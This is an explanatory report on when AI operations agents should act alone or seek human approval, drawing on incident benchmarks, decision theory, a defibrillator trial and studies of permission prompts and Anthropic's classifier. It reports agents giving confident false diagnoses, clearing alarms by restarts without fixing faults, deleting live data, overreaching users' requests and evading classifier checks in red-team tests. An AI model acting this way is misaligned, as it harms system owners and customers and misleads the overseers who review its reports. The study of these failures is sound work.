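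Thirteen of the 90 problems involve kinds of failure that earlier benchmarks did not cover, including faulty hardware and metastable failures. Without noise, agents both diagnosed and repaired these problems far less often than those taken from older benchmarks: in 17.9% of runs versus 63.7% for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, 28.2% versus 60.8% for Claude Code, and 15.4% versus 57.8% for Codex. Thirteen problems is a small sample, however. With noise, Claude Code's score on the new problems rose from 28.2% to 48.7%, close to its 52.0% on the old ones, and it is hard to see why noise would have helped.

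In nine runs without noise, no agent identified the failing disk as the cause, and no diagnosis scored above 0.22 out of 1. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or the application's handling of errors.

Some wrong answers were also very specific. In one metastable problem, a bad setting made programs stop constantly to clear unused memory. An agent saw a gap of about 300 milliseconds between two services and concluded that a network rule was adding about 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed. An engineer asked to approve removing it might reasonably take the specific figure as evidence that it did.

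An agent can name the right component without understanding the failure. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of 5,000 investigations by AI agents, compared their reasoning with manually checked accounts of how each fault had spread. Agents often located the fault correctly but failed to reconstruct the links between the affected services. In unsuccessful investigations, they often strayed from the affected services or failed to use decisive evidence.

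### Successful repairs from wrong diagnoses

The last column of the table is the most important result for deciding how much authority to grant. Across the combinations, agents repaired the failure in 22% to 62% of the runs where their diagnosis was wrong. Codex without noise repaired the failure in 63.7% of runs, and both repaired it and diagnosed it correctly in 53.3%, so about one in six of its repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. For Stratus with Kimi K2.5 under noise, more than one in three repairs did.

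A diagnosis with six yeses out of nine counts as wrong, even though it may name the right component and describe the damage correctly. Some of these repairs therefore followed a partly correct diagnosis. Clark and colleagues found two common ways agents succeeded after a wrong diagnosis.

One way to choose a repair is to match the symptom to a known remedy without understanding the cause. An agent might restart a program that has stopped responding because restarting usually helps. This is sometimes good practice. Kephart and Chess's accounting system also returned to its old version before anything had identified the faulty module. The remedy deserves trust to the extent that it has worked for that symptom before and does little harm when it fails. The agent's explanation of the fault gives no further reason to trust the remedy, because the agent would have done the same with a different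 explanation. The method fails when two faults share a symptom but need different remedies. A program may stop working because it has too little memory or the wrong password, and adding memory fixes only the first problem.

The other is repeated trial, in which the agent attempts a repair, sees that the failure persists, forms a new hypothesis and tries again. It may have found the real cause by the time it succeeds. Without noise, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 3.82 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.88 after a correct one. It also inspected the system more after a wrong diagnosis, running 66 read commands during the repair compared with 17. Under noise, it averaged only 1.61 attempts after a wrong diagnosis, and its success rate after such a diagnosis fell from 62% to 44%. Clark and colleagues found that it often ran out of time in the noisy runs, which probably explains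 much of the drop.

This second method relies on the agent to detect its own failures and do no damage along the way. Each attempt changes a live system. Stratus can undo a failed attempt before trying again, but an agent without that ability may leave several useless changes behind. SREGym has no real customers, but in the online shop, a repair that worked on the fourth attempt would mean three failed ones while people were trying to pay.

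Which success rate matters more therefore depends on how much authority the machine has. When it only advises, the diagnosis rate matters more, because an engineer acts on the diagnosis. When it acts and reports afterwards, the repair rate matters more, but some reports will give a false cause for a repair that worked. A programmer who relies on such a report may fix the wrong code and leave the fault to return. Requiring approval works poorly when the machine finds a repair by repeated trial, because the engineer has to approve a series of mistaken proposals before one works.

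A correct diagnosis does not guarantee a repair. The agents repaired the failure in only 68% to 89% of the runs in which they had identified the cause.

### Clearing the alarm without repairing the fault

The repair rate is only as reliable as the test of success. ITBench, an earlier benchmark that Jha and colleagues published in 2025, also places agents in live systems with simulated faults. Clark and colleagues, some of whom also worked on ITBench, report that a generic restart loop can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without diagnosing the fault. The loop restarts programs until the alert clears, and the benchmark counts this as success even though the defect is still there.

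The same thing could happen in the shop, where restarting the payment servers would silence the alarm for only about twenty minutes. If the owners judge the software by whether the alarm clears, it will appear to have repaired the service several times in one afternoon.

SREGym checks the state of the system instead of the alert. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the condition in which the agent leaves the system. The study gave 18 combinations of agent and model three attempts at each of 12 tasks, such as restoring power to a server or recovering a damaged database. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart, but only 38.9% of those on cleaning up afterwards.

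The cleanup figure comes from two tasks, so it can't be treated as a general rate. One task recreated an incident at a university computing centre. The agent had to restore trust between a rebuilt server and its network, then close the incident record. Agents removed the open-incident marker in 1 of 54 checks. Leaving the marker in place was an administrative lapse, but some repairs did more harm. In the same task, some agents fixed the trust problem but made another server unreachable. In other tasks, agents deleted live copies of data or wiped a machine to force it back into its group.

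Investigation can cause damage too. In the database task, the evidence needed for recovery was in a log of recent changes. Opening the database before copying that log could trigger a routine process that discarded it. Thirteen of the 18 combinations made this kind of mistake at least once. An owner who requires approval for repairs but lets software investigate freely may not prevent this damage.

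### Results with newer models

The models in the SREGym table are no longer the strongest. InfraBench allows a rough comparison with stronger ones because it ran several of Anthropic's models in Claude Code, including the Sonnet 4.6 that SREGym used. With partial credit for incomplete repairs, Sonnet 4.6 scored 52.6% on average, Opus 5 scored 83.1% and Fable 5 scored 89.2%. Sonnet 4.6 completed 36.1% of its attempts perfectly and Fable 5 completed 77.8%, so Fable 5 still left something wrong in more than a fifth of its attempts.

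Newer models have also done well on SREGym-Lite, a smaller selection of SREGym's problems. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that the agent sold by their company, Cognition, correctly diagnosed and repaired all 17 faults with either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition ran the tests itself, but the benchmark's public leaderboard also shows a perfect score for a competing agent, CloudThinker, with GPT-6 Astra. The earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had reached 76.5% in other agents.

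These scores make SREGym's original figures a poor guide to what the best agents can do now, but they do not show that diagnosis is solved. If the 17 faults were a random sample, an agent that could handle only 84% of such faults would still have about a 5% chance of handling all 17. Rachleff and colleagues also concede that in real systems, with old software and huge volumes of data, agents still stop at the first plausible cause. Their answer is a second agent that looks for errors in the first one's reasoning, such as mistaking a coincidence for a cause.

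Running the same investigation again may not catch those errors. Su and colleagues built a diagnostic system in which a program gathers evidence and a model called Jev chooses among possible explanations. It made five attempts at each of 21 faults and passed 80 of the 105 diagnoses, with a median time of 14.6 seconds. For every fault, it either passed all five attempts or failed all five, so repeating a failed diagnosis never corrected it.

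### Reports from real services

Evidence from working services is scarcer than evidence from test systems. Balasubramanian (2026), in *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, reviewed research on the reliability of cloud and related systems, using a language model to sort the studies by their abstracts. Of the 1,003 studies whose type of evidence was clear, 15.8% used production data or a production deployment. The rest relied on prototypes, test systems or simulations.

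*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how operators had ended real cloud incidents, and found only 25.87% of the predictions correct. The models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, are old by now. One of the wrong predictions concerned an incident in July 2022, when Google's customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. Google ended the incident by switching off attachments and reversing a configuration change. The model predicted that Google had found the root cause, restored uploads, informed users and reviewed the incident, which would fit almost any outage.

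A vendor's results on live incidents also fall far short of a perfect benchmark score. According to Business News This Week's *ResolveAI Launches SRE-1 Production AI Model*, ResolveAI tested its diagnostic model on 49 production cases, five times each. A single investigation found the cause 38.8% of the time, up from 6.9% before training. ResolveAI chose hard cases, so the model would probably do better on ordinary alerts. The company says its complete system solved about twice as many incidents as general-purpose coding agents on a separate set of 178 alerts.

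Cognition's account of its customers is more favourable. Rachleff and colleagues write that at AngelList, an investment platform, their agent handled half of all incidents from start to finish and identified root causes 3.5 times as often as the in-house tool it replaced. If both tools faced the same incidents, the old one identified the cause in at most 29% of them, so it was a weak baseline. We also can't tell from this ratio how often the new agent was wrong.

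ResolveAI and Cognition built the systems they describe and have a commercial interest in them. Their numbers may still be accurate, but they chose the incidents, the comparison and the measure of success. An owner considering such a system would also want to know how often it made an incident worse, compared with how often the engineers did.

Time savings are especially hard to attribute to an agent. At Krafton, the company behind the game PUBG: Battlegrounds, the average time to repair an incident fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3, and the time to detect one fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6. In TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, Krafton engineer Junghun Kim credits the company's incident-response system, including its records of who owns which code and how severe each incident is. Krafton had also introduced AI assistance, so a vendor could easily have presented the improvement as its own achievement.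 Kim's team still limits AI to helping human responders, because it "can still make wrong judgments during incidents" and some of its possible actions would be hard to reverse.

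## When acting at once is better than asking

Asking an engineer to approve a repair takes time, and she may approve a bad repair anyway. Asking is worthwhile only if her review prevents more harm than the delay causes. The system's owners can compare the two harms if they can estimate five quantities.

Suppose the online shop's payment page keeps crashing. The shop's operations agent attributes the crashes to a batch of corrupt duplicate records in the order database and proposes to delete them. If the agent is right, payments recover, but if it is wrong, the page keeps crashing and the shop also permanently loses genuine orders.

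- p is the probability that the proposed repair is right.
- H is the extra harm a wrong repair does, on top of the fault it fails to fix.
- D is the loss from delaying a right repair until somebody approves it.
- k is the cost of the review itself, which is mostly the engineer's time.
- r is the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that she rejects.

If the agent acts alone, a right repair adds no loss and a wrong one adds H. Over many such cases the average, or expected, loss is

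(1 − p)H.

If the agent asks, the shop pays k every time. When the proposal is right, the engineer approves it and the shop loses D because the repair came late. When it is wrong, she misses it in a share (1 − r) of cases and the harm follows. The expected loss is

k + pD + (1 − p)(1 − r)H.

Delay counts only for right proposals, because a wrong repair would have left the page broken however early it came. Asking is better when the second loss is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

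(1 − p)rH > pD + k.

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents and the right side is what it costs to ask her. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)H gives the lowest catch rate that makes her worth asking:

r > (pD + k) / ((1 − p)H).

With illustrative figures, in any currency, of p = 0.95, H = 1,000,000, D = 5,000 and k = 100, acting alone has an expected loss of 50,000. Asking costs 4,750 in delay and 100 in review, a total of 4,850. The break-even catch rate is therefore 4,850 / 50,000, or about 9.7%. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of wrong proposals prevents 6,800 of expected harm and is just worth asking. If the reviewer catches only 5%, asking prevents 2,500, which is less than it costs, so acting alone is better. Both catch rates come from research on how well people check machines' proposals.

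The break-even rate is sensitive to the other figures. If the engineer is asleep and the delay costs 30,000 instead of 5,000, she has to catch 57% of mistakes. If the delay still costs 5,000 but the agent is right 99% of the time, she has to catch 50.5%. At 99.5%, waiting isn't worthwhile even if she catches every mistake. Greater accuracy therefore weakens the case for review, even though each mistake still costs as much.

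### Other choices than acting or asking

The rule compares only acting and asking, and both may be bad. The shop could also leave the page broken until morning, when its engineers can find the cause by hand. Suppose this would cost 40,000 in lost sales. A wrong deletion leaves the shop with that loss as well, so the expected losses from acting and asking both rise by 5% of 40,000, or 2,000.

The agent could also move the suspect records to a spare disk instead of deleting them. Suppose the move costs 1,000 in extra time, and copying the records back after a mistake costs 10,000.

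| Option | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Ask a reviewer who catches 5% of mistakes | 54,350 |
| Delete the records without asking | 52,000 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 50,050 |
| Leave the fault until morning | 40,000 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches every mistake | 6,850 |
| Move the records without asking | 3,500 |

With the 5% reviewer, the rule favours acting alone over asking, but doing nothing beats both by more than 10,000. Moving the records beats even perfect review, because mistakes are then easy to undo. So even when approval isn't worth its delay, that doesn't justify letting the agent delete anything.

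An engineer shown only the proposed deletion may never learn of the better option. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, counts control over which options a person sees as a source of real authority.

The rule also assumes that reviewers pass every correct proposal, which is generous. Each wrongly rejected repair would leave the fault in place until morning and add 35,000 to the cost of the delay already counted. If the reviewer with the 13.6% catch rate also rejected 6% of correct proposals, those rejections would cost an average of 1,995 per proposal, slightly more than the 1,950 she saves.

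### Horvitz's thresholds

An earlier analysis, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), included doing nothing as an option from the start. Horvitz studied programs in which either the user or the software can start an action. His example was LookOut, a Microsoft prototype that read a user's email and offered to open the calendar or draft an appointment. LookOut estimated the probability p that the user wanted this help from the words in a message.

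Let B be what she gains from wanted help and C what she loses from unwanted help. Acting is better than doing nothing when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or

p > C / (C + B).

Horvitz assigned separate values to four outcomes, and B and C are differences between those values. If an unwanted calendar window does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, LookOut should open the window only when the probability that the user wants it is at least 75%. This threshold rises when she is concentrating on something else, because an interruption then does more harm, and falls when she is in a hurry and would miss the help more.

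LookOut could also ask the user whether she wants help. A question is usually less annoying than unwanted help but slower than wanted help, so asking tends to be best when the probability that she wants help is neither high nor low. This gives two thresholds. LookOut does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

The shop's figures produce thresholds of the same kind, but where those thresholds fall depends heavily on the reviewer. The table shows which of the three choices has the lowest expected loss as the agent's chance of being right rises. It leaves out the option of moving the records.

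| Reviewer's catch rate | Leave the fault | Ask | Delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Below 0.3% | 0.3% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |
| 13.6% | Below 96.1% | 96.1% to 96.4% | Above 96.4% |
| 5% | Below 96.2% | Never | Above 96.2% |

The agent should ask almost every time if its reviewer is perfect, but if the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, asking is best only in a range about a quarter of a percentage point wide.

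LookOut's question was easier to answer because it was about what the user wanted, which she knew. The shop's engineer has to find out whether the records are duplicates, and she may know less about them than the agent does.

Horvitz's other assumptions also suit a calendar better than a database. He put every outcome on a scale from zero to one, which limits how bad any outcome can be, and he counted only the benefits and harms to the user. His calculation depends on a reliable probability. The paper describes how LookOut worked but does not report any test of whether its thresholds helped people.

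Horvitz's recommendation that uncertain software should err toward "doing less" but doing it correctly does carry over well. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user choose. Moving the shop's records instead of deleting them follows the same principle.

Waiting can also produce better evidence. *Recovery Control in Replicated Systems through Autonomous Multiagent Rollout* (Hammar and Li, 2026) studies services that run on several replicas (copies of a program) so that some can fail without stopping the service. The software receives only alerts, which may be false, and must decide at each moment whether to restart a replica or wait. The model assigns a penalty of η for each moment that a failed replica goes untreated and 1 for restarting a healthy one. On these immediate penalties alone, a restart is worthwhile when the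 probability of failure exceeds 1/(1 + η), which is Horvitz's threshold in another form.

Hammar and Li's full calculation also accounts for what later alerts may reveal and how one failure makes others more likely. It adds a penalty when too many replicas are failed or restarting at the same time, because the service then stops. A restart that makes sense for one replica can therefore be a mistake if three others are already restarting. Exact solutions become impractical as replicas are added, so they approximate them by simulating the results of each choice. In their experiments, with up to 70 replicas, this method produced a lower total penalty than the restart policies now in common use.

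### When the inputs are wrong

The act-or-ask rule can produce a precise answer from a bad estimate of p. Suppose the agent reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time. If the 95% were accurate, a reviewer who catches 5% of mistakes wouldn't be worth asking. At 80%, asking her prevents 10,000 of expected harm at a cost of 4,100. The agents' repair rates on SREGym make such a gap plausible.

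A record of similar repairs gives a better estimate of p, the probability that a repair is right, than the agent's stated confidence does, but a short record leaves a wide range. If 19 of 20 past repairs were right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 99.9%. A reviewer who catches 2% of mistakes is worth asking if p is at the bottom of that range, but no reviewer is worth asking if p is at the top.

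Good results on one kind of repair also do not justify trusting an agent with every kind. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers a person who shares an AI's goals but is unsure of its beliefs. She should prefer to delegate every possible decision to it only if she "totally trusts" it. Total trust means that whenever she learns the AI expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect that too. Few owners trust an operations agent this much on every decision, though they might when it comes to restarting a web server.

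The catch rate can also be misleading. A reviewer may catch 13.6% of all mistakes by spotting typing errors but miss the deletions that cause most of the harm. The rule should use the share of expected harm she prevents, which may be much lower.

The comparison stops being useful when nobody can set an upper limit on H. If H were a billion, the break-even catch rate would fall to about 0.01%, so almost any reviewer would be worth asking. But asking the reviewer who catches 13.6% would only cut the expected harm from 50 million to 43.2 million. The owners would do better to keep the machine from taking the action, or to limit the damage it could do.

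They may also leave out harm that falls on others. Suppose 900,000 of the 1,000,000 falls on customers and the shop counts only its own 100,000. Its break-even catch rate rises from 9.7% to 97%, and it will conclude that nearly every reviewer is a waste of money. That conclusion is correct for the shop's own finances but wrong once customers' losses are included. Robodebt had a similar imbalance, because the government saved the work of checking while recipients bore the harm from errors.

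### Dessein on delegation and advice

So far the agent has been honest but sometimes mistaken. In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) assumed an agent that is better informed than the principal but has its own preferences, like Aghion and Tirole's subordinate. He compared letting the agent decide with asking for its advice, and found that the principal does better by delegating as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

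He used a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the agent loses nothing by giving advice and the principal can't verify it. A standard textbook version shows why asking can work badly. Suppose the right repair is to divert some share of the shop's traffic, and the engineer thinks every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The agent knows the right share but always prefers to divert 10 percentage points more. The engineer's loss is the square of the gap between the share diverted and the right one.

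If she lets the agent decide, the gap is always 0.1 and her loss is 0.01. If she asks for a figure and decides herself, she will expect exaggeration and mark the figure down, and the agent will exaggerate more to compensate. The most informative advice she can believe is whether the right share is above or below 30%. She then diverts 65% if it is above and 15% if it is below, and her average loss is about 0.031, roughly three times her loss when the agent decides.

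With a bias of 30 points, she cannot believe any advice. She diverts 50% every time and loses 0.083 on average, compared with 0.09 if she delegates, so she should now keep the decision.

Dessein also found that keeping a veto typically leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict with the agent is extreme. This is limited evidence against approval buttons, because he favors delegation on the grounds that advice loses information when the two sides want different things. An agent that reports honestly doesn't create that problem, and one that is often wrong lacks the superior knowledge that makes delegation attractive. The result also doesn't always hold for yes-or-no choices. In some models, an uninformed person who can only accept or reject a project gets the same outcome from advice as from delegation.

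Other assumptions can reverse the finding on vetoes. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) covers agents whose preferences don't depend on the facts. A repair program that always favoured the most drastic remedy would be one example. If the principal lets such an agent choose freely within set limits, she gains nothing from its information. Under the paper's conditions, her best arrangement lets her fall back on the status quo.

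Delegating to a better-informed machine is not always better, either. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (2024) shows that giving the agent more information never hurts a principal who can still choose her own action, but may hurt one who has to delegate, because the agent uses the information to pursue its own goals.

Deimen and Szalay (2024), in *Communication in the Shadow of Catastrophe*, find that delegating to an expert becomes relatively more attractive as extreme conditions become more likely. The decision-maker in their model incurs a loss from any change of plan and so responds too weakly to the expert's warnings, most of all in extreme conditions. They illustrate this with the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, where BP fitted 6 devices to centre the pipe in the well instead of 16, although experts had urged significant changes.

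However, the expert in the model always knows the true conditions. The model supports delegation when the danger comes from the situation and the person in charge is reluctant to respond. It does not cover a machine that causes the disaster by misreading the situation, which is the danger H measures.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

Implanted defibrillators have provided an unusually direct test of how readily a machine should act. The device monitors a patient's heartbeat and treats dangerously fast rhythms with a strong shock or a burst of small pulses called antitachycardia pacing. There is no time to ask a doctor, so doctors set in advance how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device acts.

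Doctors used to program implantable defibrillators with low heart-rate thresholds and short waits before treatment. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that these settings caused more needless shocks, but that doctors thought rapid treatment was necessary to prevent deterioration and sudden death.

The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, tested that belief on 1,500 patients who were receiving a defibrillator as a precaution. Arthur Moss and colleagues randomly assigned each patient to one of three device settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial. The therapy rates below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality Through ICD Programming* (2012). "Inappropriate" therapy means pacing or a shock for a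 rhythm that did not require it.

| Setting | When the device acts (beats per minute) | Inappropriate therapy | Appropriate therapy | Risk of death compared with conventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199, or 1 second at 200 or more | 21% | 27% | 1 |
| High-rate | After 2.5 seconds at 200 or more | 4% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Delayed | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, or 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 6% | 8% | 0.56 |

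Both cautious settings sharply reduced needless treatment. The high-rate setting also cut the risk of death by 55% (95% confidence interval 15% to 76%). The reduction for the delayed setting was 44%, but its interval just included no effect. BMJ's *Novel ICD programming reduces mortality* (2013) adds that patients fainted no more often under either setting. More fainting might be expected if the devices were leaving dangerous rhythms untreated.

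The fall in appropriate therapy is more surprising than the fall in false alarms, because it means the devices treated far fewer real arrhythmias, apparently without harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) suggests that many of the slower arrhythmias end on their own. Doctors had overestimated the danger of waiting, so they had set the threshold for action too low.

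The evidence on deaths is weaker than the evidence on needless therapy, and the college's summary calls the results "hypothesis generating". *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later analysis of the same trial, reports that only 71 of the 1,500 patients died, at least 23 of them from non-cardiac causes. It also found that patients who had received an appropriate shock had about six times the risk of death. Some of that difference may arise because the sickest hearts need more shocks and fail sooner, so this doesn't show that the shocks caused any deaths.

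Other trials support longer waits. In ADVANCE III, devices on the standard setting acted when 18 of 24 successive heartbeats were too fast, while those on the longer setting waited for 30 of 40. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports fewer inappropriate shocks with the longer setting and no increase in fainting. De Sensi, Baratta and Limbruno (2026), in *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, report that it reduced all therapies by 37%. They also describe another MADIT-RIT analysis in which a longer wait let many arrhythmias stop on their own, while the devices still treated those that persisted.

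Practice changed after the MADIT-RIT trial. Doctors in Japan had generally set devices to start treating at 150 to 170 beats per minute. According to *Cardiac resynchronization therapy with a defibrillator in non‐ischemic and ischemic patients*, the recommendation after the trial was to wait 60 seconds before treating rates from 170, or only to monitor them. But new advice does not reprogram devices already implanted, and far more patients carry a defibrillator with older settings than receive a new one each year.

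A wearable defibrillator announces a shock and delivers it unless the patient presses a button. In a European registry of 781 users that De Sensi and colleagues discuss, 22 patients held back 47 shocks. Recordings showed that 24 of the episodes were sustained arrhythmias of the kind the device is meant to treat, and the rest were fast rhythms from the heart's upper chambers. It's unclear from the registry what would have happened without the button. But a patient who can press it is conscious, so enough blood is still reaching the brain, which the device can't detect from the heart's electrical signal alone.

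## How well people check a machine's advice and requests for approval

A reviewer can accept a wrong proposal or reject a right one. Her catch rate measures only how well she avoids the first mistake, but rejecting right proposals can do as much harm as she prevents by catching wrong ones.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong proposals. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, divides its results into errors of commission and errors of omission. The engineer makes an error of commission if she approves removing a network rule because the software identified it as the problem, when a quick look at the settings would have shown that no such rule exists. She makes an error of omission if payments fail for an hour and she does nothing because no alarm went off.

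Parasuraman and Manzey attribute these errors to how people divide their attention. Someone with several jobs spends less time on the one that a machine usually handles well. Supervisors check less as the machine's record improves and as they get busier. In the research they review, experts made these errors as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions to be careful reliably prevented them.

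Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that AI agents make the competition for attention worse. A person who gives an agent a task has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time, and the agent produces plans, commands and results faster than she can read them. She is also more likely to agree with a recommendation if she reads it before forming her own view, an effect called anchoring. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers coped by taking shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

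People also ignore good advice, and false alarms give them a reason to. If ten alarms out of eleven are false, an engineer who dismisses them all will usually be right, but she will also dismiss the real one. Urging her to trust the software more would be a mistake until somebody reduces the false alarms.

A useful warning can also fail because it looks like every other message. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

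One group had to approve or deny every action, and approved 40.4% of the seven overreaching ones. For a second group, a language model let eight required actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. These participants had fewer requests to read, but still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The prompts described each action neutrally and did not explain why the model had referred it, so participants could only guess that something might be wrong.

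Some of these approvals may have been sensible. More than 80% of participants in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% of the first group and 30% of the second let it announce publicly that the user was away. Yan counts both actions as overreach because the task authorised neither, but many travellers would welcome the call even if they hadn't asked for it.

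### One dangerous command among many routine ones

Programmers who use coding agents face far more requests than Yan's participants did, and the requests are harder to read. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people handle these requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked users before running a command. Anthropic wanted to know whether a permission classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action, could review actions at least as well as users.

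The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had rejected.

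The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped six of them. They would have stopped about 17 if they had caught these commands at the same rate as the rest, so the commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people too. Requiring both a classifier and a human to approve would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers also caught fewer of the dangerous commands as the prompts accumulated, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. People in the field call this decline approval fatigue. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so part of the decline could reflect the kind of tester or task that produced a long session.

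The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files or customers to lose, and each saw only one dangerous command. Both conditions could have made them careless. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were plainly dangerous, which should have made the job easier. It's hard to know which effect was larger. Anthropic also doesn't say how many safe commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this experiment, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

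Anthropic also has a financial interest in the result, because it sells the agent's work, and an agent that doesn't stop for approval can work for longer. The gap is so large that these choices are unlikely to have produced all of it, but the 13.6% was measured only on these testers in this setting. An engineer in charge of a payment database may do better, or worse if she is on her fortieth alert of the night.

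Anthropic's records of ordinary use offer weaker evidence. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. If one command in 100 deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work. A plan comes up once, while the user is thinking about the task, and it describes the work in terms of the user's goals. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another design. The contrast suggests that people will push back when a request gives them something to judge, but it doesn't prove that they would catch a dangerous plan.

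Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. About half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without a request, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about such decisions. How closely they looked depended on time pressure, their trust in the agent, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may be a sign of fatigue. If a program turned an engineer's last thirty approvals into a standing permission, it could keep running commands that she had approved without paying attention.

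### How a permission classifier decides

An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes the classifier's design. In auto mode, Claude Code reads and searches files without review, because this changes nothing. It also edits files inside the project without review, on the reasoning that programmers can inspect and undo the edits later with version-control software. Most other actions, including shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and requests to outside services, go to the classifier first.

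The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that errs toward blocking. If it would block the action, it examines the same material again with more careful reasoning. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick judgment alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second check cut this to 0.4% but also let more dangerous actions through.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Otherwise, the agent might persuade the classifier that a deletion was safe, or a malicious web page might give it instructions. But the restriction also means that if a user asks Claude to cancel "my job" and the agent looks up a job number, the classifier can't tell whether the number came from a proper search or the agent made it up.

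In tests on 52 real cases in which Claude had done more than the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who had written "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history.

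Anthropic has since changed the classifier, partly in response to an outside test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks and inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. After the changes, the classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects Claude to do unprompted, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

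The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

Because of these results, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions from 14 August 2026. Release 2.1.283 later extended it to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

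Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves instead of relying on the classifier, and such changes make up much of an operations agent's work. The earlier post warns that auto mode is no "drop-in replacement" for careful human review of such infrastructure. This advice is compatible with the 13.6% figure only if those reviews are much more careful than the testers' were, and Anthropic has not published measurements of them.

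### When the instruction is ambiguous

An independent test by Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses. They wrote 128 requests with a clear general aim but unclear limits, such as to cancel stale jobs on a shared computer, delete old files, remove old branches of a project or restart unhealthy services. Each simulated system contained items the request covered and similar ones that belonged to another person or ticket, so an agent asked to cancel "the stale jobs" in a certain range could easily cancel a colleague's.

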